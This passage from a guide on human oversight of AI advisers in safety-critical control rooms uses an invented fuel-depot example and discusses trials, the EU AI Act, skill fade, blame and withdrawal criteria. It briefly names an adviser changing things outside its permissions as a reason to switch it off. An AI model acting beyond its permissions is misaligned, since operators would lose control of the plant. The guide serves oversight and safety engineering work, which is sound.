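This kind of validation tests whether the crew is good enough, so on its own it does not show whether the AI adviser made the crew better. A good crew may pass despite a bad adviser. The depot therefore has to add sessions without the adviser, and run the adviser by itself on the same faults. It also has to repeat the test after a significant software update, because the crew passed with a particular version.

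The scenarios should cover more than the one tank. *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments* (Preston, Sujan and Habli, 2025) reviewed 22 projects on the safety of AI and autonomous machines. Only one, a study of AI in an ambulance service, had used a method for understanding the wider work around the technology. At the depot, covering the wider work means testing the adviser during a slow shift handover, with the telephone ringing because another depot has closed its valve.

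### Simulator trials in 2025 and 2026

None of the recent trials meets all these conditions, but several come close enough to be worth a buyer's time.

#### A chemical plant

The most informative study is *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025), in which 92 people ran a simulated formaldehyde plant. Most were master's students in chemical engineering who stood in for operators, some were staff who knew the process, and the average age was 25. There were four groups of 23. The first had no special support, the second had an alarm system that filtered out minor alarms, the third also had procedures on screen, and the fourth had all this and an AI adviser. The adviser detected the fault early, described the likely consequences and gave a short list of steps adapted to the situation.

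Comparing the third and fourth groups shows the effect of the adviser. In two simpler scenarios, a failed pressure controller and a failed nitrogen supply, people with the adviser reacted sooner, recovered faster and faced fewer alarms. In the third scenario, a cooling failure set off a flood of alarms, and participants had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes. The fourth group acknowledged more alarms in this scenario, but no other measure differed significantly.

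The share of people who failed to control the fault did not differ significantly between these two groups in any scenario, so the adviser made people faster at problems that most of them could solve anyway. The simple alarm filter did better in the alarm flood. Compared with the group without support, people using it had a significantly lower error rate and kept the reactor under control for longer. This is only one experiment, with about 21 people in each group by the end, but a company with an unrepaired alarm system should probably spend its money on repairing that first.

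Amazu and colleagues tested three scenarios with plant faults but none with a faulty adviser, and they had no condition in which the AI worked alone. Their trial therefore cannot be used to estimate r, which determines whether the depot's adviser does harm. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024), an earlier experiment on the same simulator, describes a suggestion box that shows the cause of a predicted failure even before the alarm. Participants had to click to acknowledge a suggestion before following it, but a tester would still need to find out whether they had checked it.

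#### A power grid

Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025) tested GridOptions, which gives dispatchers a range of ways to relieve overloaded power lines, in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*. All eight senior operators who use the tool at TenneT, a Dutch grid company, took part in their own control room.

Each of the eight participants did 11 small tasks. Four needed no help, two asked about the last tasks, and two needed help more often, but everyone finished. Three of the eight then worked on larger tasks and rated the tool 92 out of 100 for usability and zero for workload. Two of those three were included because they had done very well in the first session, and the zero workload rating probably means the tasks were easy. Average trust among all eight was moderate, at 69.

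The trial shows that dispatchers can use the tool, but not that they manage the grid better with it, because they did not do the same tasks without it. Viebahn and colleagues say they included no case in which the AI offered a poorer solution, and they suggest testing such cases next.

#### Nuclear control rooms

*AutoGraph* (2025), which presents a framework for automating procedures in digital control rooms, used six graduate students as operators on a full-scope simulator of a Chinese plant with two reactors. The students worked under deliberate time pressure and used a card that required them to verify each action in two steps. The researchers observed no errors of omission. An assistant can't lower an error rate that is already zero, so a trial like this needs harder tasks or many more people.

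Students can still be useful if researchers check the results on professionals afterwards. The NRC ran three large experiments in which novices did common control-room tasks, with a formerly licensed operator on the research team playing the senior reactor operator. It then repeated the work with formerly licensed operators on a full-scope simulator. A company could test an AI adviser the same way, using students to discard poor designs cheaply and trained crews for the final test.

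#### Air traffic control

In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, British researchers Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) describe a demanding test of the AI alone. They put AI agents through part of the course that NATS, the main British air traffic company, gives its new controllers. The agents can practise on about 30 exercises. Like trainees, they then face three half-hour exercises that neither they nor their developers have seen.

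Instructors watch each run and write a report on the agent's safety, controlling, planning and coordination. An assessor reads the three reports together to look for repeated faults in technique. An agent has to be satisfactory in every area, so it can't make up for poor safety with efficient routes. An agent, like a human controller, would get a poor mark for keeping two aircraft apart only by luck, even if the aircraft never came close.

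To check the examiners, the researchers also had at least seven instructors independently mark each of 19 runs, which mixed agents with human trainees. The two agents tested, one using written rules and the other an optimisation method, were prototypes. The "human in the loop" is the instructor who marks the work, and no controller uses the agent's advice. The method therefore covers one of the three conditions. The same exercises could cover the other two if trainees did them with and without an AI adviser.

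### Design choices that change the result

If a test finds too many joint misses, the depot can choose among several remedies. The table shows how some of them would affect the invented pair, assuming that the operator acts on every correct warning.

| Design | r | Pair misses |
|---|---|---|
| Operator relies on the adviser | 0.9 | 36% |
| The same, with an explanation attached to each warning | 0.9 | 36% |
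| The same, but the adviser marks half its misses as "cannot judge" | 0.6 | 24% |
| Operator checks carefully, but both use only the gauge reading | 0.6 | 24% |
| Operator records a check first, then sees the adviser's result | 0.44 | 18% |
| Operator checks carefully, and the two use different instruments | 0.3 | 12% |

**Independent data** gives the best result in the table. If the adviser and the operator both look at the gauge, both may miss a slow, smooth fault. The adviser could use line pressure and pump speed instead, while the operator compares the gauge with the flow meter. There is little direct evidence for this. In Yang and Park's study, students' errors on two actions were less dependent on each other when the actions were on different parts of the screen. In the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, combinations in which people and AI handled different parts of the task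 did better, whether measured against people alone or against the better of the two. The researchers warn that such comparisons between experiments can't establish the cause.

**The order of advice** matters because people find it hard to judge independently once they have seen an answer. In the table, the operator drops one correct finding in five after seeing that the adviser has found nothing, which raises r from 0.3 to 0.44. The medical experts and the cadets both answered before seeing the advice, and their low rates of automation bias fit this idea, but neither study compared one order with another. Better evidence comes from an experiment that Zana Buçinca and two colleagues at Harvard published in 2021. They tested designs that made people think before using the advice, including one that asked for their own decision first. People followed wrong advice less often with these designs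 than with ordinary explanations, but they liked the most effective designs least.

This works for scheduled checks, such as comparing the gauge with the flow meter halfway through a filling. It is much harder for continuous monitoring, because nobody should delay a warning about a possible overfill. If warnings always appear immediately, the operator can take the absence of one as an all-clear.

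**Explanations** from AI systems have helped less than many of their supporters hoped. Vaccaro and colleagues found in their 2024 analysis that explanations made no significant difference, and suggested that researchers might give them less attention. Gagan Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's answer whether or not it was right. In the 2026 analysis, however, AI systems that explained their answers brought larger gains over people alone than systems that didn't. This may be because generative AI gives better explanations, or because the experiments that used explanations differed in other ways.

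Even a perfect explanation would not help when the adviser misses a fault, because the adviser then has nothing to explain. The operator instead needs a continuous view of what the adviser is doing. Engineers call this transparency, and *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (2019) tested it on a full-scope nuclear simulator. In the tank example, the panel could show which instruments the adviser is reading, when it last received data, and what level it predicts. A crash would then be visible, and an operator could notice that the predicted level matches the stuck gauge.

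**Stated confidence** also made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis. One reason may be that systems usually give a confidence figure only with an answer, so the operator sees none when the system is silent. In the table's version, the adviser reports when it can't judge a gauge, and the operator then checks as carefully as before. When the adviser marks half its misses this way, the pair does better than the operator alone. The depot can test this on recorded faults, before involving any crew, by counting how many of its misses the adviser marks. It should also count how often the adviser marks sound gauges, since operators will soon ignore the message if it appears at one filling in three.

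## Keeping authority, skill and responsibility in place

Even a good test covers only one version of the adviser and the crews who took part. Once the adviser is in service, the supplier will update it, experienced operators will retire, and the rest will get used to it. The operating company therefore has to keep checking that operators can overrule the adviser, can work without it, and don't take the blame for other people's decisions.

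### Article 14 of the AI Act

Human oversight is the ability and authority of a person to understand, override or stop an AI system. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires it for systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. According to the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, suppliers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
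- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output in any situation
- stop the system, with a button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

Article 26 also requires the company that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

The adviser in the invented depot could easily meet the last item on the list, because no safeguard depends on it and switching it off is always safe. An AI system that controlled a power grid's voltage would need something to take over if it were switched off.

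None of this is binding on control rooms yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July, and National Law Review reports that the duties for AI in critical infrastructure now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI that is a safety component of a regulated product, the new date is 2 August 2028, according to the law firm VdA. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, from the law firm McCann FitzGerald, adds that infrastructure systems already in use before December 2027 stay exempt unless their design changes significantly. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make theirs comply.

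### Which control rooms the Act covers

Many control-room advisers will probably fall outside Article 14 even then. McCann FitzGerald lists three conditions for an infrastructure system to count as high-risk: it must be a safety component, the company using it must be an officially designated "critical entity", and it must be used in digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Petrol is not on the list, but a depot's adviser could still come under the Act as part of a regulated product, such as equipment for explosive atmospheres. A separate program that only reads the gauges probably would not. A depot in Britain is outside EU law.

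For power grids, the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives rather inconsistent examples, so the answer depends on how one reads them. It counts a system as high-risk if the system detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions on critical functions such as stability or shutdown. It does not count a system that warns the control centre of an impending outage, because the warning is only one precaution among several and the dispatcher decides what to do. The difference may not be clear to a dispatcher. The examples come from draft guidelines, on which the Commission consulted until 23 July 2026, according to its *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*.

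The Commission's reasoning about the outage warning is also incomplete. The Commission correctly points out that a false warning does not cause an outage, but it does not address dispatchers who stop looking for trouble because the system has given no warning.

The amended definition of a safety component could narrow the scope further. Under the European Union's new regulation, a system has a safety function if its supplier intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems meant solely for user assistance or optimisation do not count. Suppliers therefore have a reason to describe an advisory system as user assistance. A company that buys one should ask whether its operators will rely on it for safety and, if so, apply Article 14's list regardless of the supplier's description.

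### Nuclear and aviation regulators

Nuclear regulators mostly think their existing rules can accommodate AI. The NRC reviewed its regulations and more than 500 guides, and concluded in October 2024 that they were generally sufficient for AI, with some gaps. Nuclear Engineering International lists training and human factors engineering, the areas that matter most to operators, among those gaps. The American, British and Canadian regulators also published joint principles that year, but state that these are neither requirements nor guidance (CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC, 2024).

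Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) sets goals and leaves companies to show how they meet them. *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes how ONR and companies from the industry worked through two uses of AI for analysing images. ONR found no fundamental reason why these uses would be incompatible with its rules, though it says the findings are not a formal position. The participants concluded that safety cases have to consider how relying on AI affects skills and awareness, now and in the long term. A company can hand some work to its suppliers but stays legally accountable. According to ONR's summary, research it commissioned has not found a suitable way to assure AI whose failure would have significant consequences, but AI used together with conventional technology looks more promising.

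Aviation regulators are writing AI-specific requirements. EASA's guidance, for example, sets objectives for explanations, teamwork and workload. The AI Act affects aviation indirectly. *Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation* (Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij, 2026) explains that the Act amended aviation law so that rule-makers have to take its requirements for high-risk AI into account. The FAA's 2024 road map treats AI as a tool for which people remain responsible, and separates systems that are fixed after training from those that keep learning.

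Aviation's rules are based on less experience than this suggests. According to Stroeve and colleagues, AI for the cockpit and the air traffic control room is at the research and development stage. In Brussels in the summer of 2026, about 240 aviation professionals discussed AI for safety work. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Data and AI for Operational Safety* (2026) reports that they consistently rejected AI as a decision-maker and complained that AI tools for this work have no clearly defined route to approval.

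A nuclear company has to argue its own case under general rules, while an aviation company will increasingly have to meet a list of requirements. Both approaches rightly keep a person or company responsible, but naming a responsible person does not ensure that they are able to do the job.

### Showing that the operator can do the job

One expert quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* complains that too many people see human oversight as a "panacea". Ben Green, an American researcher, made the argument in more detail in 2022. He examined 41 policies that required people to oversee government algorithms, and found evidence suggesting that people cannot do what most of these policies require. The policies could make things worse by making flawed systems seem respectable and shifting the blame to the people overseeing them. Green wants organisations to produce evidence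 that oversight works before they rely on it.

The AI Act asks for less than that. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, criticise it for placing the duty on suppliers, even though much of the bias comes from the setting in which people use the system. They also question whether making people aware of the bias is enough. It probably isn't, since a tired operator who knows about automation bias can still glance at a panel showing no alarms and move on.

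Compliance with human oversight requirements is also hard to check. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a choice between checklists, which are simple but may prove nothing, and experiments with real users, which are expensive and apply only to one setting. Standards offer little help so far. Vatn and Myklebust write in *Human factors in the age of AI* (2026) that even the next edition of IEC 61508, the main international standard for safety electronics, will treat human factors only briefly.

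A depot can get a fair way with four checks, each of which it can fail:

| What the operator needs | How to check it | On the tank |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Freeze the gauge in an exercise while the adviser stays silent. Can the operator find the fault from the screen? | Yes, if the flow meter is on the same screen. No, if the adviser's panel has replaced it |
| Time | Compare realistic response times with the time available under the worst conditions | Enough from the high-level alarm when all three depots are open. When only this one is open, the operator is late 84 per cent of the time |
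| Competence | Have each operator run a filling with the adviser off, and name the kinds of fault it misses | Depends on the person, so check every one |
| Power to act | Find real cases where someone went against the advice, and ask what happened to them afterwards | A reprimand for an unnecessary stop fails the check, whatever the policy says |

If any of these conditions is not met, the depot should stop counting the operator as a safeguard against that fault and set the probability that the operator fails to respond to 1 in the risk model. The depot then either fixes the condition or gives the task to a device, as it did when it had the high-level alarm close the valve.

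### Skill after months with an adviser

The competence check needs repeating, because an operator who passes it in the first year may fail in the third. The best-known evidence for this comes from a 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. The system marks suspicious growths on the doctor's screen during the examination. The researchers compared examinations done without the system in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

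| Examinations | Number | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 25.3% |

An adenoma is a growth that can turn into cancer, so a fall of six percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) matters. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

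Vatn and Myklebust cite the study as evidence that relying on AI can lead to a decline in human performance. It may be, but nobody assigned patients at random to examinations with or without AI, so the two groups could have differed. The centres also did 1,382 examinations in the second period, 74 per cent more than in the first, so the doctors may have been more hurried. The oddest result, in the last row of the table, is that even with AI, doctors found adenomas less often than they had without it a few months earlier. Lost skill would not easily explain that, but a change in patients or workload could.

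Control rooms also differ from endoscopy in how much practice people get at spotting problems. These doctors found something in about one patient in four, so they had constant practice, whereas a depot operator's gauge sticks once in 1,000 fillings. The operator therefore has less skill to lose, but also almost no chance of noticing that it has gone.

Aviation has better evidence on which skills fade, though it concerns older automation. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' hand-flying was mostly intact, even when they rarely practised it. They had more trouble with mental tasks such as tracking their position without a map display and recognising failed instruments. In 2016 Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Jürgen Hoermann tested 126 pilots on a manual approach and found that hand-flying can fade too.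 Long-haul pilots, who land less often, flew the approach less accurately, and recent practice predicted performance better than total experience.

More recent industry publications mostly raise concerns about skill loss without measuring it. ONR considers skill loss particularly important where people make the final decision on an AI system's recommendation, or have to step in when the system is unavailable. Both conditions apply to the depot.

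### How much practice

No study establishes how much operators should practise without an AI adviser. Existing rules for keeping a licence are the nearest thing to a standard. American airline pilots need three take-offs and landings every 90 days. American reactor operators must work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts a quarter, and they also take regular simulator training and tests. Since 2013, the American aviation regulator has encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions allow, but that advice did not specify how many hours.

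These figures are conventions, and none came from an experiment on AI. Research on skills in general supports the idea behind them, but not 90 days specifically. People lose more skill the longer they go without practice, and they tend to lose more on mental tasks than on physical ones.

The depot therefore has to start with a guess and correct it. It could hide the adviser's panel during one filling in ten, or 20 a year, which gives each of the five operators on the rota about four. The risk is small because the gauge will stick during a hidden filling only about once in 50 years, and the fixed 25-cubic-metre rule, the alarm and the trip all still work.

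Hidden fillings keep operators in the habit of checking, but the gauge is nearly always sound, so operators don't learn to recognise a fault. To learn this, each operator needs about two exercises a year in which the gauge freezes and the adviser stays silent. The operators already close the valve 200 times a year and need no extra practice at it.

Ten such exercises a year also let the depot measure whether operators catch enough of the faults the adviser misses. The adviser is worth having only if they catch more than a quarter. If the pass mark is six out of ten, operators who catch only a quarter would pass about 2 per cent of the time, while operators who catch 70 per cent, as they did before the adviser arrived, would pass 85 per cent of the time. After a failed year, operators get more practice and the depot carefully reviews whether to keep the adviser.

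### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies technology, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. In Elish's account, blaming that person protects the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. One of her examples is Three Mile Island, where blaming the operators drew attention away from the valve light and the training.

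On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, could choose where to look and could brake or steer at any time. A video programme was streaming on Vasquez's phone, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that Vasquez had been looking down for much of the trip, including most of the six seconds before the crash.

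Uber controlled nearly everything else. Its software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification of her, and its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. When the software identified an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, it waited a second before responding, because Uber wanted to avoid braking for false alarms. Uber also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. Some months before the crash, it had cut the crew from two people to one. It filmed its drivers but seldom watched the recordings.

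The NTSB named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and poor supervision of its drivers as contributing factors. In 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, which had settled with members of Herzberg's family. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

There is a serious case for holding Vasquez responsible. The job was to watch the road, Uber's rules banned phones, and Herzberg had no other protection. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. If a flaw in the company's design excused a driver who did not watch, safety drivers would have little reason to watch in the cars that need it. Vasquez's lawyers disputed part of this account, saying the programme was only playing in the background while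 Vasquez read work messages.

The case therefore fits Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone only in part, because Vasquez controlled whether she watched the road. An operator who looked, understood and had only a second to act would fit it better. But Uber was also partly to blame. It had given one person a dull monitoring task of the kind people are known to do badly, removed the colleague who might have helped, and rarely checked how the work was going. A fair outcome would have had consequences for those decisions as well.

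A depot can apply the same distinction by asking whether a similarly qualified person would have done the same in the same situation, a test that Neil Johnston, a pilot and researcher, suggested in the 1990s. If an operator watches a film instead of making the halfway check, the answer is probably no. If the adviser crashes and its panel still looks normal, most people would have been fooled, and the fault lies with whoever accepted the panel for use.

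The Flight Safety Foundation recommends naming, before the system goes into use, who is responsible for the model's performance, data quality, human review and corrective action. At the depot, the supplier is responsible for the list of faults the adviser can and cannot detect, a named manager for the decision to use it, the staffing and the version that is running, and the maintenance manager for the gauge and flow meter. The operator on shift is responsible for making the checks and acting on the written limits, provided the four conditions in the earlier table hold.

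### What to record

For each filling, the depot should keep:

- the adviser's version and settings, and the readings it received
- everything it displayed, with times, including "cannot judge" and any gaps
- the operator's own check, made before seeing the adviser's result
- what the operator did next, and how long it took
- what turned out to be true, from a hand measurement or a technician's report.

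People most often forget the last item, and the others are of little use without it. Article 26 of the AI Act requires companies to keep a high-risk system's logs for at least six months. Six months is far too short here, because a tank's gauge sticks only about once in five years. The depot should keep its logs for as long as it uses the adviser, and pool them with other depots' logs.

### Signs that oversight has become a formality

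An override rate near zero is the usual warning sign of poor oversight, but judging it requires knowing how often the AI is wrong. Suppose the pipeline controller receives 1,000 forecasts of free space a year, and a later check shows that 50 were wrong enough to matter. If the controller changed only two forecasts, nobody was really checking them. If the controller changed 50, but only five of those were among the 50 wrong ones, the override rate would look healthy, but oversight would still be poor because the controller missed 45 errors.

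For the tank, the operator should normally reject about 97 per cent of warnings after checking them, because there are about 33 false warnings for each correct one. When the adviser is silent, the operator has nothing to override, so the depot needs the exercises with silent faults.

Other signs are easier to spot:

| Sign | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Operators accept advice within a second or two | Nobody is reading the evidence |
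| The operator's halfway figure always equals the gauge reading exactly | People are copying the number instead of working it out from the flow |
| Rejecting advice takes a form, and accepting it takes a click | The design discourages disagreement |
| Nobody has switched the adviser off outside an exercise | Operators may not know how, or may think they need permission |
| A year passes without a false warning | The adviser may have stopped working. By chance, this would happen in about 2 years in 100 |

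A manager who sees one of these should sit with a shift crew before changing anything. Setting a target for overrides would be a mistake, because operators would soon adjust their overrides to meet it.

### When to withdraw the adviser

The depot should decide in advance what will make it switch the adviser off. It should do so immediately if the panel looks normal while no data are arriving, if the version running is not the tested one, or if the adviser has changed something outside its permissions.

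Detecting slow deterioration requires figures. A tank that normally has four false warnings a year would have ten or more by chance in fewer than one year in 100, so ten is a reasonable limit. Missed faults are too rare to judge from one tank, but across 500 tanks the gauges would stick about 100 times a year. An adviser that finds 60 per cent of stuck gauges should find about 60 of these, and chance alone would seldom reduce that number below 50.

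Any operator may switch the adviser off without giving a reason, but only the named manager may switch it back on, and only after a test. This follows the rule for stopping and restarting the tank.

Switching the adviser off is safe only if operators can still find faults by themselves. If the exercises show that they no longer can, the depot should put a second person at the screen during fillings until the operators have retrained, or fill the tank less often.

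### Updates as changes to the plant

A depot should review a new version of the adviser as formally as it would a change to the trip, which it would never let a supplier replace without notice. The contract should give the depot the right to refuse an update, to know what changed, and to go back to the old version.

Changes at the depot can matter as much as changes to the software. ONR warns that an unintended shift in the data can invalidate earlier evidence just as a planned upgrade can. A new gauge, a different flow rate or an extra depot on the pipeline could all do this. It also notes that not every change needs a complete new validation, so the depot has to judge how far each one reaches:

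1. Replay every recorded fault on the new version, and compare the results fault by fault. Suppose the old version found 60 out of 100 and the new one finds 70. The new one is better overall, but it may miss 15 that the old one found.
2. Tell the operators which faults those are, since they may have learned to leave them to the adviser.
3. Run the new version in the background for a few months, while the old one stays on the screen.
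4. Repeat the crew test if the display, the kinds of fault it misses, or the operator's task has changed.
5. Record who approved the change, and set a date for checking how it went.

From December 2027, an update can also bring an older, exempt system under the AI Act, including Article 14, if the update significantly changes the system's design and the Act covers the control room.
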